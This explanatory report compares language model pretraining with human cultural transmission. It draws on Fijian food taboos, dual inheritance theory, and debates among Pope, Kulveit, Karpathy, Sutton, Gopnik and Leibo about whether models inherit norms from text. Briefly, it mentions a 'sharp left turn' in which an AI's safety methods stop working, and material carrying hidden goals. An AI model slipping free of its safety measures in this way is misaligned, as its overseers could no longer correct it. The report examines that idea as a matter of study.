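# Cultural transmission as an analogy for language model pretraining

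## Genes, individual learning and culture as three comparisons for pretraining

Large language models learn mostly from text that people wrote. Researchers often use analogies to predict what these models will favour or refuse. The genetic analogy compares training to natural selection and the trained network to an evolved organism. The developmental analogy compares training to one person's learning from experience and reward. The cultural analogy concerns pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a network learns to predict mostly human-written text. It compares this stage to the way people learn knowledge and rules of conduct from one another, which researchers in cultural evolution have studied since the 1970s.

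### A food taboo in Fiji

On Yasawa Island, in the north-west of Fiji, pregnant women give up certain seafood. In *The evolution of cultural adaptations*, Henrich and Henrich (2010) asked mothers in three villages there about 17 foods. More than 87% reported a pregnancy taboo on rock cod, barracuda, moray eel, shark and sea turtle, all of which can be toxic. Hardly anyone avoided yams or cassava. The main danger is ciguatera, a toxin that builds up in large reef fish, can harm a foetus and can pass into breast milk. The taboo is a norm, meaning a shared rule of conduct that people disapprove of or punish others for breaking. Villagers expect social or supernatural sanctions if they break it.

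Genes could explain the taboos if evolution had given women an aversion to dangerous fish. Many Yasawan women do find the smell of fish disgusting in the first trimester. But this disgust extends to all fish and lasts only those few months, whereas the taboos apply to particular species and last until the birth, with several continuing through breastfeeding. Moray eel and turtle are prized foods the rest of the time.

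Personal experience is an unreliable way to learn which fish are dangerous, even though 58% of the adults interviewed had had fish poisoning at least once. Most individual fish of these species carry too little toxin to cause symptoms, so a woman could eat barracuda many times and conclude that it was safe. When Henrich and Henrich asked women how they had acquired their taboos, fewer than 5% mentioned direct experience, and all of those also mentioned other people.

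The remaining explanation is that the women copied the taboos from other people. Most had learned them from mothers, grandmothers or mothers-in-law. Almost a third cited elders, generally from outside the close family, and almost a quarter cited *yalewa vuku*, "wise women" whom others respect for their knowledge of medicine and childbirth. Villagers largely agreed on who the wise women were, and one received 60 nominations, nearly twice as many as the next. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) reports that the women share the taboos but explain them in quite different ways, so the reasons seem to be passed on less reliably than the taboos themselves.

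The taboos may well protect pregnant and breastfeeding women. Women's yearly chance of fish poisoning fell from 7% in ordinary adult life to 4.3% in pregnancy and 2.7% while breastfeeding. Henrich and Henrich concede that these figures, which are based on recall, do not decisively show that the taboos are the cause. Nearly everyone kept the taboos, so there was no comparison group of women who ignored them.

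Copying also preserves useless rules. About a fifth of the women avoided land meat, in practice pork, and a minority avoided freshwater eels, which are harmless. Henrich and Henrich suspect that this minority had extended the moray taboo to a similar animal. Women who avoided freshwater eels matched the village consensus on the other foods 87% of the time, compared with 93% for the rest, as would be expected if they had been taught only some of the rules and had inferred others. Taboos elsewhere can be harmful. *Food taboo practices among pregnant women in Deder town, Eastern Ethiopia, 2024* cites research from Asia and Africa in which pregnant women give up milk, eggs and fruit, which worsens their own nutrition and that of the foetus.

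### Culture as an inheritance system

Cultural evolution theorists treat what passes between these women as an inheritance in its own right. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others by teaching, imitation or other social learning, a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) presents as typical of the field. The border between culture and individual learning is blurred, because even someone who experiments alone in a workshop uses tools and materials that other people shaped.

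People inherit genes from two parents at conception, but they acquire culture throughout life from any number of people, and what they pick up early can affect what they accept later. The theory calls the people copied "models", but this report calls them demonstrators to avoid confusion with AI models. *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents* describes an early study of undergraduates that found correlations between students and their parents of .57 for religion and .32 for politics. Students also resembled their friends on some questions in every domain tested. Correlations like these cannot separate teaching from shared genes, or the influence of friends from the tendency to choose like-minded ones, but they are hard to reconcile with any account in which values pass through parents alone.

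Because people copy their peers, culture can change within a generation. Boyd and colleagues describe how Jens Reimer, a prominent hunter in West Greenland, began looking in 1824 for a way to steady his kayak so that he could shoot from it. He attached a partly submerged wooden plate to the stern, imitating the rudders of European ships. It was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but their rudders were crude, and they hid them below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden version turned out to work, and over the next 50 years hunters refined it into the modern kayak keel.

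The keel is a small case of cumulative culture. Mesoudi and Thornton (2018), in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, set four minimum conditions for it: someone changes a behaviour, others learn the change socially, performance improves, and the cycle repeats so that improvements build on one another. Many researchers add that the product must exceed what any one person could invent. Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition is a favourite illustration. Ice trapped his two ships at King William Island in 1846, and the whole crew eventually died of starvation and scurvy in a place where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for almost a thousand years. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island in 1903–1904, learned from the Netsilik how to hunt seals and make skin clothing, and survived. Groups can also lose know-how. After an epidemic in the 1820s killed their knowledgeable elders, the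 Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland went without kayaks for some 40 years because they remembered kayaks but could not build them.

Humans may not be the only animals that can learn from others what they could not work out alone. In *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024) used trained demonstrator bees to teach other bees to open a two-step puzzle box. *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* also points out that people could easily work out much of human culture alone, but learn it from others anyway.

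Copying by itself does not make a population better adapted. In the mathematical models that Boyd and colleagues review, if imitation only saves people the effort of finding things out for themselves, imitators multiply until the population does no better than one without imitation. The population gains only if learners also add something, for instance by experimenting when that takes little effort, improving on what they copied, or choosing more successful people to copy.

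The theory began with two Stanford geneticists, Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman. According to *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution* (Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues, 2024), public claims that genes determine intelligence prompted them to work out how much of the resemblance within families culture could produce. They published their first two models in 1973. Boyd, an anthropologist, and Richerson, a human ecologist, followed from 1978 with models that included the learner's psychology, such as a tendency to favour some variants (competing beliefs, practices or norms) over others. Joseph Henrich, one of the two researchers on Yasawa, later helped bring these ideas into fieldwork and, with his book *The Secret of Our Success*, to general readers.

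Their approach is called dual inheritance theory. People inherit through both genes and culture, and each affects the other: where herders took up dairying, natural selection favoured adults who could digest milk. The theory differs from Richard Dawkins's account of memes, cultural units that are supposed to copy themselves faithfully from mind to mind, because it allows for error, blending and learning from many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites two critics, Joseph Fracchia and Richard Lewontin, who deny that culture has any counterpart to reproduction and natural selection and complain that the evolutionary framing leaves out social power. The cultural analogy for pretraining can hold even if these critics are right, because it requires only that people adopt norms from one another in regular ways.

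### How developers train a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. It takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. In pretraining, the training program compares those probabilities with the token the writer actually used, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this step across an enormous body of text, in which nobody has marked which statements are true or which conduct is decent.

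*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), an essay on the blog of the AI company Anthropic, gives two examples of how much predicting text can require. A network can reliably continue a worked solution to 347 × 28 only if it has learned how multiplication works. To plausibly continue a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself, the network needs some model of what each of them wants.

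Pretraining produces a base model, which continues any kind of document, whether a sermon or a scam letter. Developers turn it into an assistant by post-training, in which they format text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and adjust the weights further to bring the assistant's replies closer to what they want. Some post-training uses example replies, and some uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, a person or a program scores them, and the weights shift towards the kinds that score well. Marks and colleagues favour the view that a base model can simulate many characters and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant, though they are unsure how complete this account is.

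### What each analogy puts in the place of what

| | Genetic analogy | Developmental analogy | Cultural analogy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer process | Natural selection over generations; in AI, the long run of weight updates | One person's lifetime of experience; in AI, the training run | The passing of knowledge and norms between people; in AI, the writing of the text and pretraining on it |
| Learner | A lineage, with the organism as its product; in AI, the network | A child; in AI, the network | A newcomer to a group; in AI, the network during pretraining |
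| Signal | Survival and reproduction; in AI, the score that training optimises | Reward, punishment and surprise; in AI, prediction error and later reward | What demonstrators say and do; in AI, the next token of human text |
| Thing inherited | The genome; in AI, the weights | Inborn dispositions; in AI, the network's design and its random starting weights | Beliefs, skills and norms; in AI, the regularities of text that the weights come to hold |
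| Main mismatch | A genome does not store learned knowledge, whereas weights do | A child acts and meets consequences, whereas a model in pretraining does not | A person picks demonstrators and answers to the group; developers pick the network's text, and no group holds it to account |

Marks and colleagues find AI assistants strikingly human-like, but they call the training of language models "quite unlike biological evolution or human learning". The mismatches between training and these two processes support their view, though some matter more than others.

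Boyd and colleagues imagine an animal that makes bows but cannot imitate. It starts with the design its genes suggest and improves on it over its life, but those improvements are lost when it dies, and its offspring start from the same design. No Yasawan woman's genome holds a list of forbidden fish, but the weights of a pretrained network can hold that list and a vast amount more, so they serve as both a genome and a well-stocked memory.

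The developmental analogy fits pretraining poorly because children learn from the consequences of their actions. A child who grabs a toy sees how the other child reacts. In pretraining, the network's guesses don't change the text, so whatever it predicted, its next prediction starts from the words the writer actually wrote. Reinforcement learning is much closer to the child's situation because the score depends on the model's own output, so the developmental analogy is strongest for post-training.

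The cultural analogy fits better in how information is stored and where it comes from, since both the newcomer and the network end up holding what other people worked out. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) even classes language models as products of cultural evolution, and raises the possibility that they will conserve present-day norms and values because they train on them and reproduce them worldwide. But in dual inheritance, people inherit genes as well as culture. The women of Yasawa already had hunger, fear of illness and an evolved readiness to learn from others when they learned their taboos, whereas a network starts from random weights.

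Copying others can change what a learner likes as well as what the learner knows. Infants find chili peppers painful, and researchers failed to give rats a taste for them through reinforcement. Boyd and colleagues explain that people learn to enjoy the burn by observing others and reinterpreting the pain as pleasure. It is far from obvious that predicting sentences about people who like chilies has a similar effect on a network.

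### Knowing a norm and favouring it

An anthropologist can know the Yasawan taboo against eating moray eel and still eat it. Similarly, a language model can describe norms that it doesn't express as its own values. A model's expressed values are what its answers and choices favour when someone tests it. A model that correctly tells a user whether junior staff in a certain country may contradict their manager in public shows that it knows a norm. It shows an expressed value in the advice it gives when another user, who mentions no country, asks whether to speak up at tomorrow's meeting.

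The test is awkward to apply to a base model because the results depend so much on the opening words. The model may favour one thing when continuing a monk's letter and the opposite when continuing a general's memoirs. Researchers can fix the opening or average over many, but they have to report which they did. An assistant's answers are more consistent, but this is partly due to post-training, so its advice cannot simply be attributed to the pretraining text. A norm might be common in the training data and easy for the model to explain, yet have no effect on what the model recommends.

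A model's skill at describing norms therefore cannot decide between the analogies, because all three are compatible with a network that knows a great deal about people. They differ on what would make the model favour one course of action over another. The genetic analogy points to the score that training optimised, the developmental analogy to the consequences of the model's own answers, and the cultural analogy to what the training text recommends, how often, and who wrote it. Which of these best predicts the values a model expresses?

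## Arguments over whether pretraining inherits human culture

A model can take its values from human culture only if pretraining passes some of that culture on to it. Some researchers think it does this very efficiently. Others think copying text is too shallow a kind of learning to matter much, or that a language model resembles a library, which holds a culture's books without belonging to the culture.

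### Culture and the jump in human abilities

One of these arguments began as a dispute about how suddenly AI might advance. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had forecast a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly grow and the methods that kept it safe stop working. Human history looked like a precedent, since civilisation arose in a tiny fraction of evolutionary time. Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argued that culture explains this rapid rise and that the explanation does not apply to AI.

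In most species, Pope points out, the animals of each generation learn a great deal and then die, and what they learned dies with them. All that lasts is a slight change in the balance of genes. People pass on part of what they learn, so the next generation starts with better "training data". Pope makes a rough estimate of the difference. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes

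2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

in the time that natural selection takes to make one. If only one part in 10,000 of this learning enters humanity's lasting stock of knowledge, about 126,000 updates survive each generation. Culture then advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genes.

The update rate and the retained share are both guesses, and the calculation assumes that one brain update is worth at least as much as one generation of selection. But the retained share would have to fall to about one part in a billion before genes kept pace. A more serious problem is that most of what a person learns, such as a first language, is what the previous generation already knew. Passing it on maintains culture without adding to it, so only the share that is new matters.

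AI developers put most of their computing power into training one large network, and they keep its weights, which preserves what it learned. To imitate evolution, they would have to train vast numbers of short-lived networks, delete each one, and use the results only to adjust how the next ones start. Developers do train each new model from scratch, but Pope argues that even perfect reuse of earlier training would produce a far smaller jump than the human one, because each leading model uses so much more computing power than the one before.

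Pope applies the same reasoning to values. People today care about many things that do not help them have descendants, and writers on AI risk often take this as a warning that a trained system will behave differently once its surroundings change. Pope replies that each person learns afresh from the surroundings of their own lifetime, so ancient and modern people are separate training runs on different data, rather than one system trained in the ancestral environment and then moved to cities. On this view, as in the cultural analogy, people's values depend heavily on what they learn from. However, Pope thinks comparisons with individual learning are the most informative.

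The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), finds little comfort in this. If Pope is right, then what an AI system ends up aligned to will depend on the details of its training data and the conditions of its training, and developers keep changing both. Mowshowitz also insists that the human jump must count as some evidence. Had civilisation developed gradually over millions of years, people would surely expect smoother progress from AI. Pope answers with Bayes' rule, under which the strength of the evidence depends on a ratio:

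P(human jump | sudden jumps are a general feature of optimisation) ÷ P(human jump | they are not)

Soares's argument depends on the second probability being close to 0. Pope puts it close to 1, because he thinks culture would have produced the jump anyway. The ratio is then about 1, and the human jump is no evidence for a general tendency. This objection holds only if Pope is right about what culture did.

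Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, doubts that anyone knows this well enough. Animals passed information to their young long before humans appeared. Offspring copy their parents and acquire their microbes, and young beavers live behind dams that earlier beavers built. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the animal acts and when it sees another do the same, which seems like a lot of neurons for copying. If passing on learning was so valuable and the means already existed, it is odd that no other species made the gains humans did.

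Kulveit suggests that culture started a second evolutionary search, in which ideas and practices vary, spread between brains and outlive the people who hold them. This search found fire, symbolic language and trade. Kulveit imagines a world where a human ancestor who repeats exactly the right 128 bits can cast a spell and gain a 50% fitness advantage. The ancestors could easily pass on 128 bits, but nobody has yet found the right ones. If human culture began like that, sudden jumps in AI are more plausible.

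Pope replied that the animals were already passing on as much as their channels could carry. If genes hold G(t) units of useful information after t generations, a full channel that carries c extra units raises the total to G(t) + c, but the total grows no faster than before. Human culture can carry more in each generation than in the last, so it also makes the total grow faster.

This explains why copying among animals did not lead to a take-off, but not why the human channel did not fill up the way the animal one did. Language and writing are plausible reasons, and they are the sort of discovery Kulveit has in mind. The mathematical models that Boyd and colleagues review also support Kulveit's view on one point, because in them copying alone does not improve a population.

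The dispute matters for what a network would inherit from text. Pope sees the training text mainly as a store of what people have learned. Kulveit sees it as also reflecting a long selection for whatever people tended to repeat, which can include a taboo on harmless eels as easily as one on poisonous ones.

### Pretraining as a substitute for evolution

Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years and later led Tesla's self-driving work, is wary of comparing AI with animals but makes one such comparison himself. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he points to the zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. It cannot have learned this, so evolution must have built it in. Developers cannot rerun evolution, but they can train a network to imitate internet documents, which also produces something with a good deal built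 in. Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to reach the point where reinforcement learning becomes possible. He describes the result as a ghost or spirit that mimics people, not as an animal.

Patel objects that pretraining fills a network with knowledge directly, whereas evolution does not. The human genome holds about three gigabytes, far too little to specify every connection in a brain, so it must supply something closer to an algorithm for acquiring knowledge. Karpathy accepts the point but answers that a network does two separate things in pretraining. It picks up facts, and it develops internal circuits for problem-solving and for in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from its prompt with no change to its weights. Only the circuits resemble what evolution supplies. Karpathy suspects that the facts hold models back, and would like to remove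 much of the knowledge and keep a "cognitive core".

It is unclear which side of this division norms would fall on. The fact that women on Yasawa avoid moray eel during pregnancy is the kind Karpathy would happily remove. But a habit of softening bad news affects how a model answers many kinds of questions, so it might well survive in the core. The genetic analogy is therefore weak when applied to models' values, because if a network gets its habits of response from the same text as its facts, the part compared to genes is already cultural.

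Patel also calculates how little the weights can hold. One version of Meta's Llama 3 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which leaves room for roughly 0.07 bits per token. When the same model processes a prompt, it keeps about 320 kilobytes of working data for each token, about 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the knowledge in the weights to a hazy memory of something read a year ago. Such heavy compression presumably favours whatever many documents have in common, so the weights are more likely to retain a rule that thousands of writers take for granted than one that a single moralist states once.

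Later in the interview Patel brings up Pope's argument. People seem to have had modern brains some 60,000 years ago, yet farming began only about 10,000 years ago, and in between they had to build a culture in which knowledge could accumulate. Patel suggests that language models can skip this step, because developers can train them on the same text as their predecessors or on one another's output. Karpathy answers "yes and no". He says models lack a culture of their own, since no model writes a book that other models then read and find inspiring or shocking, and none adds to a shared notebook for its own purposes. He attributes this to immaturity, and likens the models of 2025 to gifted children with perfect memories. Kulveit had made a related complaint about GPT-4, that a user could explain something new to it and then find in a new conversation that it had retained nothing.

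Neither complaint shows that pretraining fails to pass on human culture. A child can inherit a great deal from its elders before it has anything to teach. Karpathy and Kulveit describe a learner that receives culture all at once and then, unless developers train it again, contributes nothing and learns nothing lasting.

### Imitation and trial and error

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning and a Turing Award winner, thinks the comparison with people fails earlier, because imitation is a minor part of how people learn. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), he says that a language model learns only what a person did in a given situation, not whether it was the right thing to do, because the model never acts on the world and finds out what happens.

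Sutton says that children wave their hands about, try things and see the results. Patel objects that children also try to repeat the words they hear. Sutton replies that a child may want to make the same sound but has to find the right mouth movements, because nobody supplies them. A network in pretraining, however, gets the exact token it should have predicted. Sutton says that nothing like this happens in nature, and that psychology knows "no basic animal learning process called imitation". He points out that squirrels do not go to school, and he thinks that understanding a squirrel would take someone most of the way to understanding human intelligence.

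Patel answered with an example from Joseph Henrich, one of the two researchers on Yasawa. To live off seals in the Arctic, people must make bait, find the seal, kill it and prepare the meat so it does not poison them. No one can work all this out alone. A culture develops a method over many generations, and newcomers have to learn it by copying their elders before they can improve it.

Sutton agreed, and said that cultural learning perhaps distinguishes people from many other animals. He had already conceded that schooling is an exception to his claim that nobody gets training data in ordinary life. But he called cultural learning "a small thing" on top of learning to predict and learning by trial and error, because people were animals before they had language.

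He may be right about the proportions for a theory of intelligence, but the small part is the important one for a theory of values. A squirrel can learn to avoid a food that made it ill, but it doesn't give up a food during pregnancy because its elders would disapprove. His wider denial of imitation also goes too far. Children in experiments copy even the steps of a demonstration that don't affect the outcome, as Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023) note in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*.

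His complaint about the lack of feedback is stronger, but it applies less to many norms than to practical skills. A young hunter who copies an elder badly catches no seals, whereas a network that predicts sentences about seal hunting has no independent check on whether the elders were right. For many norms, nobody has such a check. Whether to eat with the right hand or greet with a handshake depends only on what other people do and accept, and a large body of text contains a good deal of evidence about that.

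Near the end of the interview, Sutton raises a danger that applies to cultural learners in general. He imagines future AIs that send out copies of themselves to study different subjects and then merge what they learned. He warns that an AI that simply read all this in could lose its mind, because the outside material might contain hidden goals or change it beyond recognition. People have some protection because they can distrust a speaker or ignore advice, but a network can't reject documents during pretraining, so any such choice is up to the developers who assemble the text.

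### Models as cultural technologies

Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn, has long argued that people should stop thinking of language models as individual minds. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) set out this position in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*. Print, libraries and internet search let people use information that others produced. Markets and bureaucracies condense such information into prices and statistics, which lose detail but help large numbers of strangers coordinate. Large models do both, condensing a huge body of text and letting users rearrange it. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing with thousands of earlier applicants whose letters were in the training text. People inherit culture from one another through the model, but the model, like a printing press,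 does not itself inherit culture.

Farrell and colleagues argue that models seem like someone because people have always passed on information through invented characters, and chatbots are the successors of Hercules and Peter Rabbit. One of those colleagues, the statistician Cosma Shalizi, gives the technical version in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). Pretraining fits a probability distribution to the text, and a prompt restricts that distribution to what would plausibly follow the prompt's words. If a user tells a model to be an agent, the model produces the kind of text that follows a description of an agent, which Shalizi says is not the same as being one. He considers fear of such a system about as sensible as nightmares about feral library card catalogues.

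Gopnik adds a contrast between imitation, which passes on what someone already knows, and innovation, which produces new knowledge through contact with a changing world. Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik pair this with a contrast between faithful transmission and the search for truth. Culture needs both, because there would be nothing worth copying if nobody discovered anything. The three researchers argue that language models excel at imitation, and that nothing in the models' training objective is directed at truth.

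To test this, they gave 42 children aged three to seven, 30 adults and several language models small practical problems. One was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a round-bottomed teapot or a stove. The teapot works, but people associate the ruler with a compass. In a separate task that required only familiar associations, participants chose the object that went best with the compass.

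| Participant | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the object that works when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children aged 3–7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude (2023) | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 (XXL) | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing among the three objects would have scored about 33%, so text-davinci-003's score shows a clear bias toward the wrong answer. GPT-4 scored within ten percentage points of the children, so the weakness already looked more temporary than permanent.

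The preprint of the same paper, *Imitation versus Innovation* (2023), describes another test, with a machine that lights up when certain blocks are on it. The machine was new and had a made-up vocabulary, so nobody could rely on what others had told them. Four-year-olds played with it and worked out which blocks mattered. Language models given the children's observations in words struggled to do the same. The comparison was not quite equal, because only the children could choose what to try next.

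These results are now out of date. In the interview with Sutton, Patel pointed out that a model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where the problems are new each year. Sutton replied that this was not learning about the world, because mathematics involves working out the consequences of assumptions, whereas knowledge of the physical world has to come from experience. Even so, solving a new problem is hard to describe as merely passing on what someone already knew.

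The claim that models are not agents has also become less plausible. Karpathy told Patel in 2025 that he used agents such as Claude and Codex every day and found them extremely impressive, although they still forgot what a user had told them. Sutton himself allowed that a model doing mathematics can have the goal of finding the proof. Having a goal distinguishes such a model from a card catalogue.

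How well the cultural technology view holds up depends on the stage of training. Yiu and colleagues themselves count reinforcement learning among the truth-seeking processes, because such a system acts and then revises its model of the world. Developers now use a good deal of it after pretraining. These examples therefore count against the claim by Farrell and colleagues that large models are fundamentally different from agents and that scaling will not change this, at least if the claim covers finished systems. They are much weaker evidence about what a network can do after pretraining alone, so Gopnik's contrast may still describe that stage fairly well.

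*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes a middle position on whether models could participate in human culture. It borrows the psychologist Michael Tomasello's image of a ratchet, a wrench that holds its position after each turn. To advance the ratchet, a model would have to solve a new problem and also explain its solution well enough for people to learn it and pass it on.

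The comparison with libraries is incomplete even as an account of pretraining. A library can hold both a defence of duelling and an attack on it without recommending either, but a chatbot asked about an insult has to write one answer, which leans one way. Farrell and colleagues accept that markets and bureaucracies shape people's decisions without being minds. A model can likewise express values whether or not it is more than a technology.

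The view even suggests which way those answers will lean. Farrell and Shalizi restate it in *AI as social technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), calling it a "category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They explain that training for good average performance makes models more accurate in common situations at the expense of rare ones. Models will therefore handle the concerns of small or poorly documented groups worse, possibly without any sign of it. A Yasawan food taboo, if it appears in the training text at all, appears alongside far more ordinary advice on diet in pregnancy.

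### Whether text contains norms or only a record of them

Shalizi also describes what a model inherits more generously than his card catalogue suggests. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun between intelligence, which belongs to a person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence that a community has stored as habits, signs and conventions. For example, millions of people who could never have invented the alphabet learn to use it. Much of this stored intellect consists of formulas, such as the fixed layout of a scientific paper, which save writers and readers effort. Large models have learned nearly all of these formulas, and Shalizi's talk outline *Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2026) concludes that generative AI is mechanised tradition.

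Traditions also include skills that people cannot put into words. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) cite research on Hadza bow makers, whose bows provide most of the meat in their people's diet. The experts did not know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most participants justified their choices with remarks such as "it is the Hadza way". A book by these craftsmen would leave out much of what makes their bows good. Leibo and colleagues make the same distinction between explicit norms, such as laws, which are put into words, and implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which people follow without being able to state the rule.

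A norm can be unspoken and still leave traces in writing. Few people could say when a correspondence moves from surnames to first names, but a large collection of letters contains many examples of the change. Shalizi makes this point about formulas, which people usually absorb from examples and often cannot articulate. A network trained on the letters can learn the pattern from examples too. It has far less evidence of how far apart people stand when they talk, since they adjust that distance without writing anything down. Text should therefore carry norms of speech, argument and judgement much better than norms of posture or craft.

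What people choose to write about creates a different distortion. A newspaper reports a theft from a shop and ignores the hundreds of customers who paid. Novelists write about adultery and betrayal more than uneventful marriages. A learner who judged shoppers' honesty by counting incidents in print would greatly underestimate it, and might conclude that theft is normal. But reports of wrongdoing often include a judgement, such as a headline, a court sentence or a neighbour's remark. Print may therefore give a wrong impression of how often people steal but a fair idea of what others think of theft. The surplus of crimes in print will mislead models if they learn mainly from how often an act appears, but it may make the norm clearer if they also learn from the reactions around it.

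Sanctions pose the deepest problem for the analogy, because disapproval or punishment is part of what makes a rule a norm. The women of Yasawa expected trouble if they ate the forbidden fish. A network in pretraining has no reputation to lose and faces no social disapproval.

Leibo and colleagues have an unusual answer, which is that sanctions do not work mainly as punishments even among people. They treat a sanction as information. Suppose that in a context c a person is more likely to do a′ than a. A remark or gesture s is a sanction if adding it to the context reverses the order:

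p(a′ | c) > p(a | c) but p(a′ | c, s) < p(a | c, s)

The remark can influence anyone who hears it. If you tell a friend that the prime minister's conduct was disgraceful, the prime minister feels nothing, but your friend learns what people expect of prime ministers. The signals also don't have to be inherently pleasant or unpleasant, because people learn from those around them which ones express approval and which express disapproval. By this definition, pretraining includes many sanctions, since the text is full of rebukes, apologies and bad reviews, though none are directed at the network.

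Bystanders learn norms, but they usually have something at stake. A newcomer who hears a neighbour condemned knows she could be next. Leibo and colleagues do not deny that such incentives affect people. They claim only that their theory can describe the effects without a separate quantity for reward. Experiments that vary the training text can test whether written disapproval changes how a model itself behaves.

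### Predicting a norm and adopting it

A network could learn every norm in its training text and still favour none of them. Smiling at a stranger is friendly in some societies and rude or flirtatious in others, and the text includes writers from all of them. To predict each writer well, the network has to infer who is writing and apply the norm that fits. Similarly, an actor can learn to play both a pacifist and a general without adopting the convictions of either. In the developmental analogy, the network lacks consequences that would reward one kind of conduct over another.

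Leibo and colleagues reject this contrast for humans. In their theory, a person decides what to do by completing a pattern, much as a language model continues a text, so predicting what someone like oneself would do is already adopting that behavior. They model a person named Alice as an actor playing the role of Alice, who predicts what Alice would do and then does it. Three questions guide the process: what kind of situation is this, what kind of person am I, and what does a person like me do in a situation like this?

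In their example, Alice sees an apple and a banana. She recalls the sentences "Alice is hungry" and "Alice likes to eat apples", and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it, she probably takes the banana. A memory that apples are forbidden would make her even less likely to eat the apple, and would come to mind in many more situations than Bob's request. If she sees a plate instead of the banana, she needs no reminder that plates are inedible, because that knowledge is already in the weights of the network that completes the pattern.

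The theory defines norms in similar terms. An actor is sensitive to convention if it becomes more likely to take an action as examples of that action replace examples of another in its memory. A behaviour is normative when people who are mostly strangers to one another share a convention of sanctioning that encourages it. Explicit norms are stored in memory and affect behaviour when something brings them to mind. With enough repetition they are encoded in the weights and become implicit, after which argument hardly affects them. Leibo and colleagues see the same thing in AI, where developers change a model's behaviour more reliably by adjusting its weights than by putting instructions in its prompt. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), an earlier and longer statement of the theory, extends it to norm-sensitive AI systems and to societies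 of machines alone.

The theory assumes from the start that people have something like a language model in their heads, so it cannot also be independent evidence that language models resemble people. One study cited in its support found that a language model's internal activity predicted most of the explainable variation in the brain's language network as people took in sentences, but understanding a sentence is different from keeping a promise. The main argument for the theory is that pattern completion explains the facts about norms with fewer assumptions than theories in which people maximise reward. It needs fewer assumptions partly because it starts with adults who already have a culture and leaves aside how they acquired it. Alice's hunger, for example, enters the model as a sentence, whereas actual hunger makes people want food whether or not they have words for it, and nothing in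 pretraining corresponds to it.

The theory is more useful for showing that a base model, unlike Alice, has no fixed answer to the question of what kind of person it is. Alice always has an answer because she has one body, one set of memories and neighbours who treat her as the same person every day. If Marks and colleagues are right that post-training picks out one character, the Assistant, then a finished model has something closer to an identity, and the relevant question becomes what an assistant like this does in a situation like this. Its norms would then come more from what the training text suggests about helpful, knowledgeable advisers, or about AI systems, than from the average of everything people wrote.

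Shalizi would say that this is still only conditioning. Leibo and colleagues could agree and add that human character is only conditioning too. The sociologist James Evans belongs to both camps, as a co-author of the *Science* article and of the theory of appropriateness. The camps largely agree on how a model produces text but disagree considerably about whether following a norm requires anything more.

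That disagreement may never end, but researchers can test one of the theory's predictions. Leibo and colleagues expect a model trained only on material from 1950 to absorb very different implicit norms about gender, authority and public debate from one trained on material from 2025. Both models should be able to describe the norms of their own period. A harder test is whether the older model's advice also follows the norms of 1950 when a user asks what to do without mentioning a date.

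## Mathematical models of copying set beside the pretraining objective

To judge whether a model's advice follows its training text, researchers need a baseline of what the model would say if it only copied the text faithfully. Cultural evolution theorists have long had such a baseline for people, and the pretraining objective leads to the same one.

In a hypothetical example, 70% of the texts that discuss whether a dinner guest should bring a gift are in favour, and the other 30% call a gift unnecessary. How likely is a learner to favour the gift? The formulas below are from published work on human learners. Their application to training texts and all the arithmetic on the dinner gift are this report's own.

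### Three rules for copying

Let p be the share of demonstrators who hold the norm and p′ the share of learners who adopt it. In *Model 1* of *Simulation Models of Cultural Evolution in R* (2025), an online tutorial, each learner picks one member of the previous generation at random and copies that person. The chance of picking someone who holds the norm is p, so in a large population

p′ = p

This is unbiased transmission, and it leaves the dinner gift at 0.70. Kunst and Mesoudi (2024) point out in *Decoding the Dynamics of Cultural Change* that "bias" in this literature means only a statistical departure from copying at random, whether good or bad.

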